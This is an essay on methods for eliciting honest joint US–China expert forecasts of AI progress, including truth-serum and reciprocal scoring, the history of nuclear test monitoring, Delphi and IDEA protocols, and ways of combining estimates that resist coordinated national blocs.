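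The best-known method is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 percent of a panel say AGI will arrive by 2035, but the panel's average prediction for that answer was 25 percent. Those who gave it score log(40/25), or about 0.47. The other 60 percent, whose predicted share was 75 percent, score log(60/75), or about −0.22. People also earn points for predicting the others' answers well.

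Experts do best by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who expects AGI by 2035 will usually think that view is more common than those who reject it do. She therefore expects the panel to underestimate how common it is, which makes it her best answer. This reasoning requires everyone to start from the same assumptions about how opinions are spread and to differ only in what they have since learned. American and Chinese experts may well start from different assumptions about each other, which is partly why a joint forecast would be useful.

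Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a simpler method. Organisers divide forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If each forecaster expects the other group to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

Karger and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. They were randomly assigned to three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, the second competed for the same prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win them in a random draw. Error was measured relative to the third group's average, in standard deviations.

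| Group | Median error on central forecasts | Median error on the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, with prizes for accuracy | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Rewarding people for matching the panel produced central forecasts as good as rewarding accuracy did, and slightly worse forecasts of the whole range. In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change American deaths from Covid. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their median forecast for deaths in 2020 was too low, at 280,000 against an official count of just under 379,000. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had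 sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

None of these people was forecasting on behalf of a country, and there is no sign that they had anything to gain from the answers. The studies show that the method can replace outcomes when the forecasters are disinterested strangers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it for long-range questions. A later tournament on existential risk used it and also did not divide people by nationality.

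### How a bloc defeats these methods

Reciprocal scoring could mislead readers when a panel is divided into national teams. Suppose ten Americans think an event is 60 percent likely, and ten Chinese experts have agreed to say 10 percent whatever they believe (the same could happen with the countries swapped). Each American earns most by predicting the Chinese median, which is 10. If the Americans know about this agreement and want the prize, they will say 10 too. Readers would see the two teams agree, although the Americans believed 60 and the Chinese experts had not revealed what they believed.

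Mixing the teams helps less than it seems to. If each team has five Americans who answer 60 and five Chinese experts who answer 10, each team's median is 35, so an American who wants the prize should say 35. But if the Americans on the other team reason the same way, its median will be 22.5, and repeating this reasoning brings the Americans' answers down to 10. Americans who also care about the truth will stop before they reach 10. If they give the truth and the prize equal weight, they end up at about 43.

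The median protects the honest experts only when the bloc is a minority of every team. Two equal delegations can't both be minorities unless others join them, so a team might have three Americans, three Chinese experts and four people from elsewhere. A bloc of three could still move the reference answer a good deal, but couldn't dictate it. If the other seven honestly answer 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, their median is 50, and three bloc members answering 10 pull it down to 35.

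Scoring each expert against one randomly chosen person from the other team addresses a weakness of the original design by making it hard for two friends to arrange matching answers. It does nothing about a bloc that has agreed on a line, and in one respect it is worse than using the median. Because any expert might be scored against a bloc member, she will lean towards the bloc's line, however small the bloc is.

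Private reports help experts who want to be honest but are under pressure to follow an official line. If that line is 10 percent and organisers publish only the median of ten Chinese answers, as many as four of the experts can give a different answer without changing the median. This hides their disagreement from their ministry, but also from readers. Privacy doesn't change the answers of experts who agree with the line or who would send their ministry a screenshot.

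A bloc can exploit the truth serum as well. If ten of 20 experts secretly agree to answer "not before 2040" and the rest expected few people to say so, the answer is more common than predicted and earns a bonus. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that closes at random and pays most participants according to the final prediction, on the theory that the last participant has seen the most information. If that participant may well be a bloc member, the others have reason to move their predictions towards the bloc's.

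The best fix is probably to score the delegations on how well they match a separate panel, as in the first reciprocal scoring study. For a US–China exercise, that panel could be superforecasters from other countries, whose names and answers stay secret until everyone has reported. No delegation could then raise its score by agreeing on a shared answer. But an expert who knew something the outside panel didn't would have a reason to leave it out of their forecast, and the US and Chinese governments would both want a say in who sat on the panel.

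### Does payment matter to officials?

No study in this literature seems to have tested whether payment makes government officials forecast more honestly. Among other people, small rewards can make forecasts more accurate or distort them. Prizes of $100 for accuracy made online participants more accurate than a random draw did, but reputation points seem to have distorted forecasts on Metaculus. People also dislike lying, which Hoga and Lehmann think is one reason those distortions were not larger.

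An official's stakes are much larger. If the forecast could affect a promotion, and moving it from 0 to 1 is worth $50,000 to her, a k of $1,000 is useless. Limiting her shading to ten points would require a k of $250,000 on every question. Many officials also couldn't legally accept money from a panel that a rival government helps to run.

Reputation might do more, because k can include anything an expert loses by being wrong. It works best for academics, whose reputations last for decades, and less well for a diplomat who will be in another post by the time a question about 2030 is resolved. It also conflicts with privacy. An expert whose ministry can't see her answers has less to gain from giving ones that please it, but she can't build a public record. Organisers could keep some privacy and still let experts build a record by giving each one a code name, publishing her scores under it,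 and letting her claim them later.

For most panels, it will be easier to reduce b by choosing experts and questions with little at stake than to raise k. Payment can then make the experts take more care, as it did for the online participants, who also had little reason to lie.

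## Shared measurement: Soviet and American experts on nuclear tests

Paying experts for accuracy is meant to make their word more reliable. Organisers can also try to rely less on that word by finding evidence that both sides can check. Only the Americans had the satellite photographs that ended fears of a missile gap. Soviet and American scientists spent thirty years trying to gather evidence on nuclear testing that both sides could use.

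In the late 1950s both governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States insisted on a way to detect violations. Explosions in the air are easy to detect, but an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Soviet and American experts had to estimate how well a worldwide network of stations could tell the two apart. Nobody had built the network, so their estimates were in effect forecasts. Estimates that made detection look easy would help the Soviet government, which wanted a ban quickly and few foreigners on its territory. The US Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission opposed a ban, and their case would be stronger if detection looked hard.

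### Geneva, summer 1958

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a test-ban treaty. He called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the Soviets thought the scientists' talks were a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans thought they would show whether a treaty was feasible.

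The American government chose three delegates with different views. Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and James Fisk, the chairman, was considered neutral. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters he did not expect them to need political guidance. The State Department sent only three junior observers, but the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania also sent delegations. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account written for the CIA, Scoville thought these three delegations only presented papers the Soviets had prepared, which would make the four delegations a single bloc.

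The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. The experts agreed that at least five stations had to record the first movement clearly.

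The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. The Soviets estimated that this would leave 20 events a year unidentified, and the Americans estimated 100. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of any that were suspicious. The conference adopted Penney's plan, although it meant 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil, each with at least 30 people. The conference did not settle who would decide on inspections, and the Soviets wanted every member state to have a veto.

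Data changed minds at the conference. The Soviets had calculated from theory how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations from real tests and found much shorter ranges. After some argument, the Soviets accepted the Western draft almost unchanged. By contrast, neither side had experience of detecting explosions at very high altitude, and the session on those was the angriest of the conference. Participants had expected it to last a few minutes, but it took up most of a Saturday. Scoville, writing from the Western side, attributed many Soviet concessions to a political wish for agreement, so evidence was probably not the only reason the Soviets gave way.

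### How the agreement came apart

The experts had based their seismic estimates on a single underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more. Fisk told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviets that the agreed network would identify 90 percent of events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than above five. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year looked like five-kiloton explosions, instead of 20 to 100.

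Then physicists at RAND worked out how a country might hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it, but in a large enough cavity the rock would only flex and spring back, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. A 300-kiloton explosion could then look like a one-kiloton explosion. An American government panel later thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic, but even that would have put explosions of up to 50 kilotons below the network's five-kiloton limit.

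Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When the experts met again in November 1959, Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet side, treated the 1958 report as binding and the American data as mere "views". The Soviets objected that the American seismographs were not the type agreed in 1958, and they wanted to exclude readings from stations roughly 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where seismic waves arrive weakly. Richards and Zavales consider the complaint about instruments irrelevant in retrospect but see more merit in the other criticisms.

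The argument about which readings to use led to two formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For 20 kilotons, close to the largest American underground test by then, they give nearly the same magnitude, 4.95 and 5.07. For one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. The Soviets had left out the smaller explosions, so the two sides differed most where they shared the least data. The gap mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so a network looking for weaker signals has to rule out many more earthquakes.

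| | American figure, 1959 | Soviet figure, 1959 | Later figure, Nevada | Later figure, main Soviet test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.45 |
| Earthquakes a year at least that strong | 25,000 | 3,000 | about 9,000 | about 2,700 |

The later magnitudes come from formulas published in 1981 and 1992, which Richards and Zavales cite. Richards and Zavales also estimate that about 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur each year. The later earthquake counts in the table follow from that figure and the usual rule that earthquakes become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. For Nevada, the two sides' magnitudes were about equally wrong, and the experts' joint 1958 estimate of 10,000 earthquakes was closer than either side's new number. For the main Soviet site, the Soviet figures were nearly right. That was probably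 partly luck, since the Soviet Union had not yet exploded a nuclear device underground, all the nuclear data came from Nevada, and the type of rock mattered far more than most of the experts realised.

The Soviets were wrong about muffling, and one of them even suggested that it might strengthen the signal. Romney expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China to look like five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero.

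Barth found that the scientists' positions in 1959 split entirely by nationality. He found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had orders to disagree, though the split looks like strategic misreporting. Hans Bethe, a leading American supporter of a test ban, argued alongside Albert Latter, an opponent, that muffling would work. Bethe's support is persuasive because it weakened the case for the ban he wanted.

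The experts could not write a joint statement. They published an account of the proceedings with one annex of agreed recommendations and three more setting out the Soviet, British and American views. This resembles a joint forecast, since readers could see where each side stood, but it did not give the diplomats a basis for a treaty covering all tests. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests.

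### Exchanging data from 1976

By 1973 two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, had concluded that occasional meetings of experts would not produce concrete results. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) describes how their idea of a permanent group won support. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design and test a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data. Soviet and American scientists both belonged to it, and Chinese scientists were attending by 1986. This was technical work, so members did not have to agree on whether anyone was cheating.

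The Group ran its first large trial from October to December 1984. Analysts read the seismograms by eye, noted when each wave arrived and how strong it was, and sent the figures by telex over the network that weather services use. The Group reported that most procedures worked satisfactorily and some needed more development (Conference on Disarmament, 1986). In the second trial, in 1991, participants exchanged complete recordings by satellite, with data centres in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra. A third began full-scale operation in January 1995 (Ringdal, 1996) and led to the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests.

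The experts of 1958 had argued about how a hypothetical network would perform, and the Group built rough versions to find out. Its members still had political disagreements. In 1986 some delegations wanted the Group's work to take account of progress towards a complete test ban, and others replied that this was outside its scientific responsibilities. But the members could disagree about that and still send each other the same readings.

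### Measuring an explosion at the rival's site

Sharing recordings did not settle how large the Soviet explosions were. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and some Americans accused the Soviets of breaking the limit. The accusations depended partly on how analysts allowed for differences in rock between the test sites. By later formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion at the main Soviet site has a magnitude of about 6.1, which would take about 470 kilotons to produce in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula without a correction would conclude that the Soviets had tested at three times the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that analysts had made false claims of cheating because they failed to allow properly for such differences.

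In 1988 the two governments agreed to let each other's scientists measure one explosion at each country's test site. The American explosion was in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of equipment to the Soviet site, according to the captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians bury an electrical cable close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes more and more of the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

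For the Soviet explosion, the Americans measured 115 kilotons and the Soviets 122, a difference of about 6 percent. These numbers come from a *New York Times* report, because both governments kept the official results secret. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, found that they fitted estimates from seismic waves recorded far away. He also checked yields that Soviet researchers had published for older tests. They fell very close to a formula he had worked out without them, which suggests that the researchers had told the truth. Sykes concluded that all the tests at the main Soviet site from 1976 to mid-1988 were consistent with the treaty. Five of his estimates were above the 150-kiloton limit, but the highest was 170, within the margin of error. He could not rule out that the Soviets had exceeded the limit by 10 percent.

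The United States ratified the treaty in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment and the talks that followed it with making ratification possible. The effect of the measurements is hard to separate from that of the thaw in relations under Mikhail Gorbachev, without which neither team would have been allowed into the other's test site. Seismologists had also already provided much of the evidence that the Soviet Union was complying. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the most valuable result was that the scientists had met each other.

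### Could a US–China panel do the same for AI?

Yield made this agreement easier because it is a physical quantity. A kiloton is the same in Nevada and Kazakhstan, and experts can measure yield with either a crushed cable or a distant seismograph. AI capability has no such unit, and even estimates of task length change with the tasks and people the testers choose. A test score, like a seismic magnitude, can also mean different things in different places. A model trained on problems similar to the test will score higher than its general ability warrants.

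Computing power is closer to a physical quantity, and two states could in principle count the chips in a data centre or the calculations used to train a model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge that research on ways to verify these counts is among the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, because it probably does not make AI more capable. Inspectors could still learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and experts would have to keep revising the link between computing power and capability as algorithms improve.

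The second difficulty is giving both sides access to the evidence. Seismic waves cross borders without a government's permission, but the weights of a secret model do not. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that almost all Chinese models are open, so American scientists can download and test them without asking. Chinese scientists cannot do the same with the strongest American models. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model, and in June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to it. MacCarthy and Schonander consider Chinese access "politically radioactive" and would keep it off the agenda, which rules out a close copy of the 1988 experiment for now.

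They want the two governments to exchange testing methods instead, and each to act on what it learns without bargaining. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". He does not expect either side to believe the other's assurances. But he argues that if Chinese officials say they test for some danger, American experts can usually tell from a detailed conversation whether the officials have thought seriously about it.

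Exchanging methods would give a panel less than the 1988 experiment did, because the two sides would not be measuring the same thing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an Anthropic co-founder said the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks gave results similar to his own company's. That is encouraging, but similar results from separate tests could be a coincidence. If both laboratories tested the same open models, each side could better interpret the other's reports about its secret models, though it would still have to take those reports on trust. Two bodies measuring task length would also have to test the same open models.

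The main objection to joint tests is that they could help a rival build what they are supposed to detect. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen lists the steps that people find hard, which is useful to an attacker. Sheehan accepts that safety and capability are hard to separate in some areas, but he would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. Bucknall and colleagues add that a rival could gain more than its partner, learn other secrets, or plant a hidden weakness in shared tools. They rate joint evaluations as harder than shared protocols, which mostly record what both sides already know.

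This objection is strong for biology and cyberattacks, and weaker for ordinary software tasks, which the most widely used capability forecasts rely on. Even there, both sides would want to keep their questions private, as METR does, but they could agree on how many attempts a model gets, how much computing it may use and how to time the people it is compared with. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recommends restricting talks to matters unrelated to national security, mostly the safety of commercial products. That would make talks easier to hold, but would leave out the capabilities that worry governments most. The paper also found that Chinese evaluations focus less on capabilities relevant to national security and more on politically sensitive content, so agreeing on what to test may take time.

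Choosing the experts could be as hard as choosing the tests. At the AI talks in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, a similar mismatch to the one in 1958, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation and that China has a similar problem. A panel of scholars would avoid some of these problems but would have no right to test anything secret.

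Joint AI tests would also have to be much more frequent. The Group of Scientific Experts could leave seven years between its first two trials because the physics of explosions did not change. Tests of AI can become too easy within months, so a panel would need to repeat its measurements perhaps every quarter.

Repeated measurement would matter even more for a forecast than for a treaty, because the seismologists were measuring explosions that had already happened. Suppose American and Chinese experts disagree by a factor of two about how long a task today's best model can complete, and want to know when models will manage tasks 64 times longer. Settling that disagreement would bring their dates closer by the time one doubling takes, which is between four and seven months at the paces METR has reported. If they also disagree about the pace, with one side expecting a doubling every 3.6 months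 and the other every seven, the six doublings would take about 22 months at the faster pace and 42 at the slower one. A single joint test would not reduce that 20-month gap, but a year of quarterly tests might, since the measured length would grow about tenfold at the faster pace and only a little more than threefold at the slower one. The experts would still have to judge whether the pace will last.

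## Rounds of estimates and ways to combine them

Even with shared measurements, American and Chinese experts would disagree about how long the pace of progress will last. Organisers need a way to collect their judgements, let each expert learn from the others, and decide what to publish. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which grew out of an attempt by American experts to think like a Soviet planner.

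### Seven Americans and a Soviet plan

Around 1951, researchers at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, wanted to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a set amount. A very large computer model would have required extensive data, and guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would still have dominated the result, as Linstone and Turoff point out in *The Delphi Method* (1975). So the researchers asked seven experts to choose the targets and estimate the number of bombs from a Soviet planner's point of view.

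The seven experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. They answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, without debating the problem with each other. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360, so the ratio of the highest to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2. The study stayed secret for a decade, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

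Nobody ever found out the right number, so the narrowing of the estimates doesn't show that the experts became more accurate. Seven Americans guessing at a Soviet planner's thinking could all make the same mistake, as the analysts who expected a large Soviet bomber fleet did. The practice continued, for example in the CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971). Agreement among the seven also didn't settle the question for readers with a stake in it. The Air Force, which had the long-range bombers, welcomed the RAND study, and the Navy rejected it.

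Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967) set out the steps that became standard. Each expert privately answers a written question, such as the year by which some technology will exist. The organisers calculate the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and send both to everyone without naming anyone. Experts may then revise their answers. Those still outside the middle half must give reasons, which the organisers summarise and circulate. The others can send counterarguments before everyone answers again. The median of the last round becomes the group's answer. Dalkey wanted to keep confident talkers from dominating, since studies of committees had found that the members who talked most swayed the group whether or not they knew more.

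### Persuasion or pressure

Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the spread of answers usually shrank with each round. Critics suspected that the experts were giving in to group pressure. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) called the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and urged governments and companies to drop the Delphi method until experiments had justified it. He admitted that he had not proved that most Delphi results were wrong.

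In an experiment reported in Dalkey's 1967 paper, 23 people answered twenty factual questions, saw a summary of the group's answers and answered again. Another 11 people answered twice with no feedback or reminder of their first answers. The spread of answers narrowed by similar amounts in both groups on all but two questions, and the second group was just as accurate. Most of the narrowing therefore seems to have come from thinking about the questions again. The feedback did have some effect, though. Among the people who saw the summary, the middle half of the second answers fell inside the middle half of the first on all twenty questions, compared with thirteen in the other group. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey later found that how far people moved depended on both their distance from the group's median and their distance from the truth, so they were probably responding to both the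 crowd and their own doubts.

Dalkey compared questionnaires with structured discussion among ten graduate students. The questionnaires did slightly better, but the answers they produced were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth. He couldn't tell whether the students were tired or had run out of information. With groups this small, the result is only suggestive.

In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer describe a Delphi they ran in which a class of transport planners weighted nine goals. The feedback was mostly charts, with few written reasons. The participants who ended closest to the majority tended to be the least satisfied with the process. The researchers suspected that some people had conformed only on paper and would later return to their original views. If national delegations did the same, their joint forecast would be a negotiated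 number that some of them didn't believe.

Scheibe and her colleagues also proposed a better stopping rule, which is to end the rounds when the pattern of answers stops changing rather than when the experts agree. Organisers count how many people would have to change their answers to turn one round's chart into the next, then divide by the size of the panel. For one goal, the figure fell from 6 people out of 21 (29 percent) to 2 out of 21 (10 percent). The researchers treated anything below 15 percent as stable, because about that share of people moved between rounds even when they already gave the most common answer. A panel with ten experts' estimates near 10 percent and ten near 60 percent could pass this test and publish two clusters, whereas organisers who required agreement would keep pressing the experts to converge.

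None of these panels was split by nationality. They consisted mostly of American students and researchers who gained nothing from the answers.

### A Delphi between two delegations

A bloc can exploit experts' tendency to move towards the median. Suppose ten American delegates have orders to stay at 60 percent, while ten Chinese experts honestly start at 10 percent (the roles could be reversed). The median is 35. If each Chinese expert moves halfway to the median in every round, their estimates rise to 22.5, then to about 32, then to about 39. After three revisions the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 21, although nobody has offered any evidence and the American delegates haven't moved. A reader might credit the exchange of views for this convergence.

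*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes two usual stopping rules: stop when nobody changes an answer, or stop after a number of rounds fixed beforehand. Under the first rule, a side that refuses to move can simply wait for the other to give way, so fixing two rounds in advance would be safer. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) also recommends settling the stopping rule beforehand, and warns that a Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". It would also help to circulate data and reasons before any numbers, and then to show every answer on a chart instead of the median. If the answers form two equal groups far apart, the median falls between them and matches nobody's answer.

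Anonymity is harder to keep between two delegations than within a single profession. If the answers fall into two clusters, everyone will guess which cluster belongs to which delegation. The language and examples in written reasons also reveal which side wrote them. A translator could put every reason into both languages in the same plain style, though some nuance would be lost. Joint forecasts also have to deal with misunderstandings between participants from different cultures, since "likely" or "autonomous" may suggest a different number after translation. Linstone and Turoff mentioned such misunderstandings but set them aside because they can occur in any kind of meeting.

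The moderator sees every answer with its author's name, edits the experts' reasons and chooses what to send back to them, so neither government should employ her. The delegations will still want to check her work. One auditor from each side could inspect the records, with the names removed, once the exercise is over. Publishing all the answers under code numbers would let each expert check that she recorded his correctly, but it would also let him prove to his ministry what he said. For the same reason, voters in a secret ballot usually don't get a receipt.

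Some delegates need permission to change a number. If the second round comes an hour after the first, they will repeat their first answer without time to consult, and if it comes six weeks later, they will give their ministry's answer. A ministry could approve a range in advance, but a delegate who is allowed to say anything from 5 to 30 and comes to believe 50 will say 30. Organisers should preferably invite people who don't need clearance. If they can't, they should state next to the forecast which delegations had limits, so that readers don't mistake an unchanged number for a firm belief.

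### The IDEA protocol

Experts who never talk to each other can't easily find out that they have read a question differently. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps Delphi's private estimates but puts a discussion between them. Hemming lays out the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. Organisers recruit a diverse group, and each expert studies the problem alone and gives a first estimate. The organisers show the group its anonymous answers, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the reasons for them. Each expert then makes a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates.

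To estimate a quantity, each expert gives, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the first two. If two experts both guess 100 hours for next year's best time horizon, but one gives a range of 80 to 120 and the other 30 to 400, the group can start by discussing why the ranges differ. Asking for the extremes first should keep experts from settling on a number and then building a narrow range around it.

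*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test in which 76 people with varying knowledge of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, working remotely in eight randomly assigned groups, forecast 14 future events there. The pooled group answers were almost always more accurate than those of individuals. Discussion cleared up ambiguous wording and further improved both individual and group answers. This is good evidence that the protocol works among people who want the right answer, but these participants had no national sides to defend and were not trying to influence a treaty.

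*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* was written for conservation, a field with little money for meetings, and the remote version of the protocol would suit two countries whose experts may not get visas. However, discussion brings back some of the social pressure that Delphi was meant to remove. A junior researcher won't contradict the head of her delegation on a video call, so her second estimate, made after the discussion, matters more than her first. She should send it privately to the moderator, and her delegation should never see it. The moderator could publish each side's median and spread, which would show whether a delegation's estimates had changed without revealing whose.

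An old Delphi study suggests that the organisers should collect answers from each nationality separately before any mixed discussion. Chester Jones, also in Linstone and Turoff's book, had 61 experts from four US Air Force organisations rank thirty proposed weapons and support systems, and ran a separate three-round Delphi in each organisation. The system planners, who probably knew most about which systems mattered for national defence, agreed with each other less than the laboratory staff did. Jones thought a combined panel could have shown false agreement, because the less expert majority would have converged and hidden the planners' doubts. The planners also gave more weight than the laboratory staff did to systems far in the future. Jones found no sign that the experts favoured their own fields, which is encouraging, though they all served the same air force.

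A US–China panel could copy this for the first estimate and then mix the groups, since an argument about what Chinese regulators will allow is more useful when a Chinese expert takes part. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers mainly need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, and a mixed group is well placed to find out.

### Combining the answers

The last step of IDEA is to pool the answers, and the formula matters more than it seems to. With one side at 10 percent and the other at 60, the plain average is 35 percent. Another common method averages the odds. A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and 60 percent means 1.5. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

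√(0.111 × 1.5) ≈ 0.408

Odds of 0.408 are a probability of 0.408 / 1.408, or about 29 percent.

The plain average suits a reader who thinks one side is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean of the odds gives the same result whether forecasts are combined before or after new evidence shifts everyone's odds by the same factor. If a test result doubles everyone's odds, the 10 percent estimate rises to 18 percent and the 60 percent estimate to 75, and their plain average is 47 percent. A government that had kept only the old average of 35 percent and doubled its odds would get 52 percent. With the geometric mean, both methods give 45 percent. Two governments that update a published forecast separately would at least not diverge because of the arithmetic.

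The geometric mean of odds is easy to abuse. If one side says 60 percent and the sceptical side says 0.1 percent instead of 10, the plain average drops from 35 to 30 percent, while the geometric mean drops from 29 to under 4. If either side says zero, the combined forecast is zero.

Larger panels have more ways to combine estimates. Suppose two delegations have ten members each, and the honest estimates in each delegation are 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 percent. The mean and median of all twenty are both 30 percent, as is the trimmed mean, which here drops the four highest and four lowest estimates and averages the other twelve. The table shows what happens when some members of one delegation agree to answer 90 percent instead. In each row, the honest estimates of those members average 30 percent.

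| Experts who say 90 | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 36 | 30 | 33 |
| 4 | 42 | 33 | 35 |
| 8 | 54 | 43 | 54 |
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 64 |

The median holds up best until the whole delegation joins the bloc. It then does worst, because the tenth answer is 50 and the eleventh is 90, which puts the median at 70. The trimmed mean works as long as the bloc is no larger than the number of answers dropped from each end. With eight people in the bloc, four of their answers remain after trimming, and the trimmed mean does no better than the plain mean. Averaging the odds doesn't protect against a bloc. If four of its members say 99 instead of 90, the plain mean rises from 42 to 44, while the estimate from the geometric mean of the odds rises from 42 to 54.

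The median and trimmed mean also don't help against mild, widespread exaggeration. If all ten members of a delegation add 20 points, as the shading formula predicts for experts with modest stakes and modest pay, the mean, median and trimmed mean all rise from 30 to 40, because no answer stands out for the formulas to discard.

A third group of experts from other countries would help here, as it would with reciprocal scoring, though both governments would again want a say in choosing it. If the organisers take the median of each group, and then the median of those three numbers, one delegation can't push the result above the higher of the other two medians. For example, if the other two medians are both 30, the result is 30 even if every member of the delegation says 90.

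### Cooke's classical model

All these formulas weight every expert equally, although some forecast much better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model to measure how well each expert forecasts and weight their estimates accordingly. Organisers ask the real questions and about ten others whose answers they already know or will soon learn, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three figures, which she thinks the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below.

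If she judges her uncertainty well, about 5 percent of the true answers should be below her low figure, 45 percent between low and middle, 45 percent between middle and high, and 5 percent above the high one. The method measures how far her results depart from that with

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in each of the four bands and p is the share expected there. A standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) turns the result into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

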